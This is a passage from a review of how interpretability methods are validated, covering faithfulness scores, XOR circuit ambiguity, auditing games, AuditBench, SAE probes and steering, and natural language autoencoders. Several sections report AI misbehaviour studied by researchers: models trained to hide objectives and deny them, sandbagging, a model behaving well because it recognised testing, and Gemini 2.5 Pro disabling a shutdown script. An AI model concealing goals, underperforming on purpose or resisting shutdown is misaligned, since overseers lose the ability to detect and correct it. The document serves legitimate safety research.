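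| The same, with integrated gradients | 24.4% | 1.10 | 37.6% | 1.44 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 | 39.9% | 1.40 |
| Subnetwork probing on edges | 13.2% | 1.96 | 42.9% | 11.75 |

The range of 13.2% to 24.4% is less alarming than it sounds, because chance may account for some of the reversals between nearly equal circuits. Each circuit was tested on 100 prompts with three sets of replacement values, so on a task with one answer per prompt, a loss of one point is three answers out of 300. The score also came from different prompts than Q did. But among the altered circuits for the language-model tasks, 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs differed by at least five points, even with values from other prompts. Switching to other common scores, based on differences in logits or probabilities, didn't solve the problem.

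A more basic difficulty is that Q depends on the same kind of intervention that Geng and colleagues are questioning, because they measure it by running the isolated circuit with values from other prompts in the rest of the network. When F also uses values from other prompts, the experiment compares two measures under similar conditions. One measure uses the whole distribution of answers and the other uses only the top answer, so they can disagree without any distortion. When F uses zeros, the experiment shows that zeros and resampling favour different circuits, but it can't independently show that resampling is right.

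In one InterpBench network, where the planted circuit's mechanism is known, scoring with zeros ranked altered circuits above the planted one in 71.7% of comparisons, even though the altered circuits' Q was about 61 points lower on average. This counts against using zeros to find that circuit, but it doesn't settle the question, because the InterpBench networks also favour resampling by design. Gupta and colleagues trained them to withstand swaps with activations from other inputs and found that zeros could disrupt them.

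Geng and colleagues tested their explanation more directly on 100 misranked pairs from the second experiment. They chose pairs whose Q differed by at least half a point and whose misranking persisted on new prompts. They kept both circuits fixed and restored some of the outside signals to the values the full model computes on the same prompt. They tried up to 50 sets of signals for each pair and counted a success only if a set corrected the ranking on both the original prompts and new ones.

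They succeeded for 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that had been misranked with values from other prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections they had defined was enough, typically the outside inputs to a single component. Small details of the surrounding context can therefore determine which circuit looks more faithful.

The figure should be interpreted cautiously, because the pairs were selected and the search had many chances to reverse rankings that were often close. Running the same search on pairs that the score had ranked correctly would make the figure more informative. If restoring signals reversed those rankings just as easily, the experiment would show that the scores are fragile, but not that restoration makes them more accurate. Geng and colleagues also note that a restored signal may give the circuit information it couldn't compute itself,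 so they offer restoration as a diagnostic rather than a better score. Researchers can already use the result by checking whether a preferred circuit still scores higher than the alternatives under several kinds of replacement.

### When every test allows many explanations

Even if none of these problems arises and an explanation passes every intervention, another explanation might pass them all too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such alternatives in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

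There are several ways to build XOR from simpler operations. One algorithm computes "a or b" and "not both", and checks that both are true. Another computes "a but not b" and "b but not a", and checks that at least one is true. They always give the same answer, but their intermediate steps differ. The inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) produce different intermediate values in the first algorithm but the same ones in the second. One would expect at most one of these algorithms to describe what a particular set of neurons computes.

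Méloux and colleagues searched using the field's two common strategies. In the first, they looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when run alone, and then tried to interpret each neuron in them as a logic gate. They found 85 such circuits, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

Their other search started with the two algorithms above and looked for neurons whose activations correspond to the intermediate steps. It found 159 mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy of 1, including some for each algorithm. By the usual standard, the network implements two different algorithms, each in several places.

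These numbers might reflect how simple the task is, since XOR has only four input combinations. Larger networks had even more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to about 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity.

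Méloux and colleagues couldn't search a large network exhaustively, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. These results don't show how many explanations a language model has. It uses the same components for many tasks, which may rule out some explanations, but it also has far more components that could form part of one. Méloux and colleagues say that anyone who thinks the problem of multiple explanations disappears in larger models needs to show why.

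Rival explanations can arise because researchers are free to choose how activations correspond to an algorithm's variables. Sutter and colleagues could explain even random networks because they allowed any mapping. A flexible enough mapping can recover the input from the activations, compute the variable's value itself, and find replacement activations that produce the desired output. The mapping then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network, much as an overly powerful probe does.

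### Ways to narrow the choice

One remedy is to restrict the mappings, for example by requiring each variable to correspond to a direction. This rules out mappings that can fit anything, but the restriction needs to be justified, because a network may represent a variable in a more complicated way that a search limited to directions would miss. The success of non-linear methods in the MIB competition suggests that this is a real risk. Even a mapping as simple as a direction can also mislead, as the perceptron direction that Makelov and colleagues found did.

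In the experiments by Méloux and colleagues, choosing the simplest or sparsest explanation was not enough to identify a single one. It would also be odd to reject a completely different algorithm because it needs one more neuron. They see more promise in stricter causal requirements, such as requiring an explanation to account for every state of the network and give causal grounds for anything it leaves out. Running a circuit alone shows that it is sufficient for the behaviour, but not that the network relies on that circuit rather than one of the other 84.

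Researchers can also state the assumptions under which their evidence would single out one explanation. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data would determine its parameters uniquely, given the modelling assumptions. Interpretability researchers could similarly say that their conclusion holds if the variable lies along one direction, no other component duplicates it, and the test inputs separate it from everything that usually accompanies it. Critics could then test each assumption. Méloux and colleagues warn that assumptions strong enough to guarantee a unique answer may be unrealistic.

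Uniqueness may not matter for some purposes. Méloux and colleagues take part of the reply by Wu and colleagues to mean that a direction is useful if it lets someone predict and control the model, whether or not the model normally uses it. That is a good defence of a method for steering a model, but a much weaker one if the aim is to find out whether a model has a hidden objective, because two explanations that agree on every test so far may predict different behaviour in a new situation.

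*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) sets out axioms for what should count as a mechanistic interpretation. The axioms borrow from abstract interpretation, a technique for analysing programs by tracking an approximation of each value. For example, an analyst might track only whether each number is positive or negative, and work out the sign of a product from the signs of its factors. Under the axioms, an interpretation must approximately capture what the network computes. It must also be compositional, meaning that the descriptions of the parts combine into a description of the whole. Palumbo and colleagues used the axioms to check a well-known earlier interpretation and a new one, of a transformer trained on 2-SAT, the problem of whether a set of two-part "either this or that" conditions can all hold at once.

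With shared axioms, researchers don't have to invent a test for each interpretation, and a failure can show which requirement an interpretation doesn't meet. A compositional requirement also catches explanations that get the final answer right with the wrong intermediate steps, but more than one explanation can satisfy it. Méloux and colleagues required each gate's value to follow from the gates that feed into it, and all 45,543 interpretations of their XOR network met that condition.

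## Tests by success at practical tasks

Since several explanations can pass the same intervention tests, some researchers also test whether a method helps with a practical task, such as finding out what a model has secretly learned to do, detecting harmful requests, or making a model write about a chosen topic. They compare how well someone does the task using the method with how well they do it using a simple alternative, called a baseline, such as asking the model directly.

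In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team noted that there is no list of a language model's true features to check results against. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders are a big step forward, these tools should already let people do things that used to be hard. The team looked for tasks that they could describe without mentioning interpretability.

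Comparing an interpretability tool with a baseline of no tool shows whether it helps at all. To show whether it is worth using, a test has to compare it with the best low-effort alternative. Quite a few interpretability tools help but do no better than that alternative.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden aim, and investigators who don't know the aim try to find it. The trainers know the aim, so the game provides ground truth for a full-sized language model. However, they know only what they trained the model to do, not the mechanism by which it does it.

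Marks and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game in 2025. They trained a model to have a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and then trained it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the objective. Sparse autoencoders could extract the hidden goal, but semantic search, which finds text by its meaning, was also a good baseline, so the result is weaker evidence for sparse autoencoders than it first appeared.

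In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked investigators to find which of ten models were deliberately underperforming, or sandbagging. Black-box access, which covers only a model's inputs and outputs, wasn't enough to identify them. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that one game can establish little. Their single team of investigators couldn't play again once it knew the answers, so the game gives no detection rate for any method. Some techniques worked in later analysis, but the researchers already knew which models were sandbagging, so this is weak evidence that the techniques would have worked without that knowledge.

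### AuditBench

AuditBench uses a language-model agent as the investigator, so researchers can repeat a game as often as they like. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one model favours Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

To teach each behaviour, the researchers trained some models on 3,000 conversations that displayed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour. Many of the models confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. The milder training taught the models to imitate evasive answers, and the stronger training (KTO) also penalised confessions. With 14 behaviours and four combinations of training, the benchmark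 has 56 models.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, can chat with the model and usually has one extra tool. It ends each run with ten guesses, and another language model decides whether any of them is right. Each combination of model and tool gets 16 runs. One of the ten guesses could be right by luck, so the differences between tools are more informative than the success rates.

Several of the black-box tools change what the model has to write. Prefilling supplies the first words of its reply, user sampling makes it write the user's next message, and text completion has it continue raw text outside any chat. In the "scaffolded" versions, a second language model, instead of the investigator, writes many varied prompts for the tool.

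| Tool added to ordinary chat | Hidden behaviour found |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations run by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The last row is a white-box tool, meaning a tool that reads or changes the model's internals, because steering adds a vector to the activations to change the model's behaviour. AuditBench has five white-box tools. On models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and received the same milder training. On models with the stronger training, they lowered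 success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues had refined their tools on 12 models with the milder training, which may account for some of this drop.

Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, but they helped in one case. The investigator found a model's hidden opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which pointed to features about AI governance and criticism of government. Scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion, which require fewer resources, each succeeded in 15 of 16.

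In another case, the investigator failed to use a good clue from a tool. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this type of failure the tool-to-agent gap. The investigator also ignored some tools, and never used plain text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available. Steering towards honesty harmed the investigation because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

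### Unusually readable models

A model with an implanted behaviour may be much easier to interpret than one that developed the behaviour in ordinary training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow material, such as false facts about baking cakes or risky financial advice. One member of the team trained 20 of them, and the other 13 came from other researchers.

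Their method runs the model from before fine-tuning and the fine-tuned one on the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text, and computes the average difference in their activations at a middle layer:

δ_j = average over texts of (h_j after fine-tuning − h_j before)

Here h_j is the activation vector at token position j, and the method uses only the first five positions. The text has nothing to do with baking, yet when Minder and colleagues translated δ_j into words, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning material, depending on the model. Adding a multiple of δ_j to the model's activations made the model write text much like that material. For example, a model trained on cake facts produced something like a recipe when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

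They then gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5. It identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models after at most five exchanges with each. An agent without the results identified it for only 39%, even with 50 exchanges. The comparison is fair because both agents could question the original model as well as the fine-tuned one. This is one of the clearest cases of an interpretability method outperforming a black-box baseline.

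This success may depend on how people make such models. Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting, because every training document concerns the same subject and the model can reduce its errors by always representing that subject. To test this, they replaced the part of the activations along δ_j with its value from before fine-tuning. The models got worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, and two of the three tested got better at predicting ordinary text. Broad fine-tuning of the kind that turns a model into a chatbot left little or no trace.

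Researchers can make the traces much weaker by mixing unrelated text into the training data. Even one unrelated document for every ten on the subject weakened them substantially, and with equal amounts of each, the agent's grades no longer averaged above 2 out of 5. However, the models may also learn the intended facts less well, and Llama 3.2 1B learned them much less well.

Sheshadri and colleagues accept that their models may be unrealistically easy to audit. They respond mainly by varying how they train the models, so that a tool can't do well on all of them by exploiting one kind of trace. Half the conversations used to train their conversation-trained models were ordinary ones, which is similar to the remedy Minder and colleagues recommend, and these models were harder to audit.

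The objection weakens some results more than others. If narrow training makes a model's internals unusually readable, it should help white-box tools, yet these tools still did worse than the best black-box tools on AuditBench. The objection is stronger against a white-box tool that succeeds only on document-trained models, since its success may well depend on traces of that training. Black-box tools can benefit from artificial training too. Scaffolded text completion found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with the milder training against confession, probably because those models had learned from raw text and the tool prompts them to produce more of it.

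There is also some evidence that simple baselines can match interpretability methods at finding how one model's behaviour differs from another's. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found that an improved baseline, in which a language model describes the differences, did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders. The baseline usually described the differences at a more abstract level.

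### Sparse autoencoders as detectors

Smith and colleagues chose a task similar to that of the invented researcher with the harmful-request probe. They trained classifiers to recognise harmful intent in requests to a Gemma 2 model. They then tested the classifiers on requests from other collections, with jailbreaks (wording designed to get around a model's refusals) that hadn't appeared in training. The tests also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to list synonyms for the key words in a dangerous question.

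They expected sparse autoencoders to have an advantage. An ordinary linear probe can use every number in the activation vector, so it can pick up accidental differences between the two classes. A probe restricted to a few dictionary items should be more likely to rely on the concept itself and so work better on new kinds of request.

The results were the opposite. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A probe using a single dictionary item couldn't fit even the training data. A probe using about 20 items did well on familiar requests but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Fine-tuning the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations than on the activations themselves, so the autoencoder seems to discard some of the relevant information.

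The near-perfect scores are surprising because the probes in *False Sense of Security* did badly on unfamiliar datasets. One likely reason for the better scores is that Smith and colleagues first removed spurious formatting differences between their harmful and harmless examples, such as whether a request ended in a bracket. They also trained on harmless requests with harmful-looking content. Sparse autoencoders, which scored lower than the probes, had helped them find the formatting differences and so improve the probes' training data, although they think they could have found the differences without sparse autoencoders.

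Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar conclusion about probing in general. In their summary of the research, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they report that probes built on sparse autoencoders don't consistently beat baselines in difficult conditions, and that their results had become substantially more negative since an earlier post. Simple alternatives also did about as well as autoencoders at finding spurious correlations and poor-quality data, uses for which autoencoders had at first looked promising. The researchers don't rule out that autoencoders are useful for other tasks.

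### Sparse autoencoders as steering wheels

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested whether methods can detect a concept in text and whether they can make a model write about it. For the second task, a language model grades each response from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the concept (c), follows the instruction (i) and reads fluently (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

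A response with grades of 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5, and a response with any grade of 0 scores 0. This stops a method from scoring well by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" over and over.

Prompting the model to include the concept was the best way to steer it, followed by fine-tuning. For detection, the best methods included difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. Sparse autoencoders weren't competitive on either task. Like distributed alignment search on MIB, the other interpretability methods had the advantage of learning from labelled examples.

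Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underestimated sparse autoencoders because many of the features had poor labels, which language models had written. In place of those labels, they used the subject tags, such as "baseball", that users give their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They looked for features that were active on a large enough share of the words in posts with a given tag and on few other posts. They then filtered out features that seemed unlikely to affect the model's output and kept the 50 best matches.

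Features chosen this way steered much better than the original ones, though still worse than prompting. At several of the sites, they roughly matched the score AxBench had reported for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains only a small addition to the weights.

This is at most a partial reversal. The LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts. The new concepts were probably easier, since prompting also scored higher on them, and LoRA might have too. The new procedure also picks the features that best match a tag, so the result shows that some features steer well, but not how many do. Still, easier concepts can't fully explain why the gap between steering and prompting mostly closed on the concept grade alone. It is fair to conclude that AxBench tested the features and their labels together, and that the labels partly caused the features' low scores.

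### Should interpretability aim for complete understanding?

Results like these contributed to a change of direction at Google DeepMind. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. They now choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, try the simplest methods first, and measure progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for the real goal and can be tested on today's models. They think they would have learned more about sparse autoencoders in 2024 from such tasks than from measuring how accurately autoencoders reconstruct activations, because nobody knew how useful a given improvement in accuracy was.

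Their leading example comes from Anthropic. Before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, apparently because it recognised that it was being tested. When researchers computed a steering vector for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They did this with only a very incomplete understanding of the model, and sparse autoencoders did no better than the steering vector.

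Sometimes the simplest method is to read a model's written reasoning, without examining the network's internals. Nanda and colleagues did this after Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down. They found that the reasoning was confused about whether finishing the task or allowing the shutdown took priority. Once they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

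Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the older goal of complete understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares it to using a proper debugger, and partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which can give a misleading picture. He also argues that people who know why a safety technique works can better predict when it will stop working, which matters because future systems will probably differ a great deal from current ones.

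Gao argues that ambitious interpretability work does get feedback. Researchers can replace a feature's activations with ones predicted from its written description, or scrub everything outside a circuit, and measure how much the model's performance drops. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests he can think of, so there is plenty of room for measurable progress. He cites his team's work on training models with sparser connections as an example. In those models, half a dozen neurons and attention channels explain behaviours about as complex as indirect object identification, whereas the GPT-2 circuit for that task has over two dozen heads of 64 channels each. The comparison favours his team's work, as he partly acknowledges, because his team trained new models to be interpretable and the GPT-2 researchers had to explain an existing one.

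One reader replied that complete understanding is impossible, because being certain of the answer to even one question would require proof that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns it. Components that compensate for one another also make approximate answers hard to trust. The reader added that if Gao would settle for good approximations, it isn't clear how his programme differs from the pragmatic one. Christopher Potts, one of the researchers behind AxBench, is more hopeful in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He points out that biologists aren't deterred by living things, which ought to be harder to understand than closed, deterministic systems that people built.

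The practical disagreement is mainly about how to judge ambitious research before it has produced anything useful. Nanda and colleagues want to judge it by how much it helps with tasks, though they count testing a prediction about a model's behaviour as a task. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026), a forum post, objects that if interpretability always has to compete with easy black-box methods, work will survive for beating the baseline rather than for producing understanding. That is a real risk if understanding takes many years to become useful. But researchers who exempt their work from such comparisons can keep improving a metric that turns out not to matter, as Nanda and colleagues say they did.

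This dispute is about the aims of research and doesn't settle what justifies believing an interpretation. Gao has ambitious aims but is roughly a pragmatist about justification, since he proposes to use imperfect metrics and replace them as people discover their flaws. Someone with modest, practical aims could still refuse to trust any tool that hadn't first passed tests on planted mechanisms.

### What success at a task validates

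A false interpretation can still help with a practical task. The direction that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2's perceptron changed the model's answers, although the model didn't normally use it. In an audit, a feature with the wrong description could still lead an investigator to the right topic. This would count as a success on AuditBench, which grades only the final guesses.

The same doubt applies to the steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the vector reduced the model's awareness of being tested, the higher rate of misaligned behaviour is evidence of misalignment that this awareness had hidden. But the rate would also have risen if the vector just made the model behave worse. Nanda and colleagues recognise that ruling out such side effects is a central difficulty. A useful check would be to subtract other vectors of the same size and see whether they also raise the rate.

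A true interpretation can also fail to beat a simple baseline. The features for programming problems were a correct clue that the investigator failed to use. Smith and colleagues point out that the model may not represent harmful intent as a single basic concept. If so, the autoencoder could be working as intended, and the linear probe could do better because it combines many concepts that the autoencoder keeps separate. And when someone can solve a problem by reading the model's written reasoning, even a perfect account of its circuits adds little.

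Losing to a baseline is good evidence that a method isn't the best choice for that task, but much weaker evidence that its interpretations are false. Repeated losses are stronger evidence against a method. Smith and colleagues changed course because several similar failures, in probing, steering and removing knowledge from models, made it hard to believe that sparse autoencoders were a major advance.

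Success supports an interpretation to the extent that a wrong interpretation would have led to failure. Researchers could measure this in the AI-regulation case by giving the investigator the same sparse autoencoder with its feature descriptions shuffled. If the investigator still found the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs, the improvement must have come from something other than the descriptions, perhaps from prompting the investigator to explore more widely. If it found the behaviour in only 1 of 16, the descriptions must have carried real information about the model.

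For some purposes, success at the task is enough. If the hypothetical researcher wants to block harmful requests, and her probe correctly classifies both new jailbreaks and harmless requests that look dangerous, she has validated it as a filter, whether or not the model uses the direction she found. But she has validated it only for requests like those she tested. A tool's success can also depend on the models it is tested on. Scaffolded text completion, the best tool overall on AuditBench, lost most of its advantage on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession. Nobody yet knows which AuditBench models, if any, resemble one that develops a hidden aim without anyone intending it.

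## Tests of one method against another

Researchers often check an interpretability method by comparing its results with another method's. This works on any network, because it requires neither a planted mechanism nor a task with a known answer. How to interpret a match or mismatch depends on how the methods are related. One may be an estimate of the other that takes less computation, the two may be competing ways to answer the same question, or researchers may be using several older methods to check a new one.

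### A cheap method and the costly one it estimates

Activation patching needs a separate run of the network for every component it tests, which is very expensive in a large model. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed as a shortcut, estimates the effects of all the patches at once. Suppose a component has activation a on the original prompt and a′ on an altered one, and L is a measure of the output, such as the logit difference. Patching this component alone changes the output measure by L(a′) − L(a). Attribution patching estimates that change with a first-order approximation:

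L(a′) − L(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

Here ∂L/∂a is the gradient on the original prompt. One run on each prompt and one backward pass provide these numbers for every component.

The formula assumes that L changes linearly as the activation moves from a to a′. In 2024, Kramár and colleagues described two situations in which this assumption gives badly wrong estimates. One occurs when an attention head already attends almost entirely to one token. In a simplified case with two tokens, the weight on the first is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the difference between their scores. At s = 6, the weight is 0.998 and the curve is nearly flat, with a slope of 0.0025. Patching s to −6 lowers the weight by 0.995, but the formula predicts a fall of only 12 × 0.0025 = 0.03. Kramár and colleagues corrected this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the computation that follows.

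The other failure occurs when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose patching a component raises L by 10 directly but lowers it by 8 through a later layer, for a total effect of 2. If the gradient-based estimate of the indirect effect is −10, the estimated total is zero and the component looks irrelevant. The correction repeats the backward pass several times, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. A component whose effects cancel will then usually get a noticeable score.

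Hanna and colleagues worked on a related problem the same year. If L is the KL divergence between the patched and the original predictions, it is at its minimum of zero on the original prompt, so the gradient there is also zero and every component gets a score of zero. They replaced the single gradient with the average of the gradients at several points between the two prompts, a method called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. In the attention example, averaging over enough points recovers the full fall of 0.995, because the path from 6 to −6 crosses the steep part of the curve.

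Kramár and colleagues judged fast methods by how little computation they needed to find the components with the largest effects under exact patching. Plain attribution patching beat the other fast methods they tried, and the corrected version did better still. This is good evidence that the estimates are close to the exact patching results. Someone who already trusts patching for a particular question can use the corrected version instead, with much less computation.

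Agreement between the estimate and patching is not evidence that patching itself gives the right answer. The formula shows that the estimate shares one of patching's limitations. If a component has the same activation on both prompts, a′ − a is zero, so its score is zero however much the network relies on it. On the x-counting network, for example, both methods can give a score of zero to the edge that carries token positions, and their perfect agreement doesn't show whether the network needs those positions.

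An estimate that disagrees with exact patching can be closer to the truth than exact patching is. When backup components hide an effect from exact patching, a gradient measured on the undisturbed run may still detect it, and a comparison with exact patching would count this as the estimate's error. Exact patching did worse than random scores on the planted circuit in the MIB benchmark, so an estimate that reproduced its ranking perfectly would have scored just as badly.

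Comparing circuits by their overlap has a similar weakness. Hanna and colleagues tested plain edge attribution patching and a version with integrated gradients. Both methods found circuits that overlapped heavily with those earlier researchers had found by intervention, but the plain version's circuits were less faithful to the model's behaviour. Hanna and colleagues recommend measuring faithfulness directly instead of relying on overlap.

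### Rivals that disagree

Attention weights determine how much an attention layer draws from each token, and many researchers have presented them as explanations of which words mattered. Jain and Wallace challenged this practice in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They trained recurrent networks with an attention layer on tasks such as classifying film reviews, and ranked the words in each text by attention weight, by gradient, and by how much the output changed when they left the word out. The attention ranking generally correlated only weakly with the other two. For many texts, they also found very different attention weights that gave almost the same output.

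In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each text and left the rest of the network unchanged, so a trained model might never produce those weights. They trained whole models to make the same predictions with different attention, and partly succeeded. But when they gave a simpler classifier each set of weights as a guide, the original weights helped it more. On some tasks, equal weights for every word worked about as well as learned ones, so there was little for attention to explain. They also pointed out that finding a second explanation doesn't refute the first.

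In 2021, Neely and colleagues examined the practice of testing attention by how well its ranking of words correlates with rankings from other methods. They compared attention with five other ways of scoring words, including integrated gradients and LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input. In most cases, no two methods agreed. If a weak correlation counts against attention, it counts equally against the method attention is compared with. Neely and colleagues concluded that rank correlation doesn't measure a method's quality and recommended direct diagnostic tests.

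Their conclusion is sound as long as nobody knows that either method is right. Jain and Wallace's result does show that researchers can't treat attention weights and gradients as interchangeable, but it means one of them is wrong only if they are supposed to measure the same thing. Suppose a classifier is 99.9% sure that a review is negative, and leaving out the word "awful" lowers this to 40%. The gradient for "awful" may still be tiny, because small changes to the input barely affect a probability so close to 100%. The gradient describes the effect of a small change to the word, while the drop to 40% describes the effect of removing it, so both may be correct.

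Users of these methods often need a single answer even when the methods disagree. In 2022, Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists, most of whom said they ran into conflicting explanations in their work. When shown such conflicts, many practitioners chose between the explanations by rules of thumb, such as preferring a familiar method.

Krishna and colleagues also showed that the amount of disagreement depends on how one measures it. Suppose one method ranks the three most important words as "not", "good", "film" and another ranks them as "film", "good", "not". The two lists contain the same words but match in only one position. The methods may also disagree about whether "good" pushed the classifier towards a positive or a negative answer.

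Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, show how a small choice can create apparent agreement. They applied one extraction procedure to two versions of a transformer trained to choose the next step in short logical proofs. One version was dense, and the other had 75% of its weights fixed at zero. For each version, they listed the ten attention heads, out of 1,024, with the most connections in the circuit. They measured overlap as the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

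The overlap of 0.666 on examples that both versions got right came mostly from how the selection rule handled ties, so it is weak evidence that the two share much of their mechanism. Many heads had equal scores, and the rule took tied heads in numerical order, which tends to put the same heads on both lists. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, although the circuits and the scores were unchanged. A separate analysis that scored individual weights had no ties at the cut-off, and its overlap was 0.006, about what two random lists would give.

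High overlap can also be close to what chance would produce. Two runs of the procedure on the same network gave an overlap of 0.78 to 0.80 between groups of connections, but for the sparse network, random selections of the same size gave 0.75 to 0.77. Some conclusions were more stable. For example, repeated runs ranked the training conditions by circuit size in the same order. Sheng and Fu compared two networks, not two methods, but comparisons of methods by the overlap of their top-ranked components also need a stated rule for ties and a random baseline.

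### A method that writes its interpretations in English

In May 2026, Anthropic introduced a method that interprets activations in ordinary English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a single activation vector where a word would normally enter the model and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and tries to produce the original vector.

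If h is the original activation vector and ĥ the reconstruction, training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖². The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation vector. A reconstructor that always produced h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same vector, and training makes it more likely to write descriptions like those that gave the best reconstructions.

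This objective doesn't require the text to be readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start by having Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each. They train both copies on these lists, and later penalise the verbalizer for straying far from this style. The FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4 after this warm start, and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training for three Claude models.

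### Why good reconstruction doesn't make the text true

According to its public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic considers an explanation good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction of the activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a text can identify an activation without correctly describing what it does. They imagine a description that makes two claims: the activation responds to apologetic words such as "unfortunately", and the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the first. If so, someone could replace the second with a false account of the activation's purpose and get the same score, as long as the new words didn't move the reconstructed vector further from the target.

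*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) shows how far reconstruction quality and truth can diverge. Zhang and Turner retrained the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, but asked Claude to write false statements for the warm start. The table compares the result with a normal run. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether the claims were true of the source text.

| Warm start | FVE after training | True claims before reinforcement learning | True claims after |
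|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's honest guesses | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Claude's false statements | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

One reason may be that Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the snippet correctly, even when it invented the rest. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each description, which concerns the last word, reached an FVE of 0.67. The false statements may also have varied with the text in ways the reconstructor learned to use.

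Training for reconstruction does constrain the text to some extent. When Zhang and Turner added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every warm-start description, training removed it completely within 100 steps. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it used up space without helping the reconstructor. A false claim that varies with the activation can help the reconstructor, and training doesn't penalize it for being false. Zhang and Turner used one small model and less training data than Anthropic, so the percentages may not carry over to larger models. Still, a single case is enough to show that a high FVE doesn't guarantee true text.

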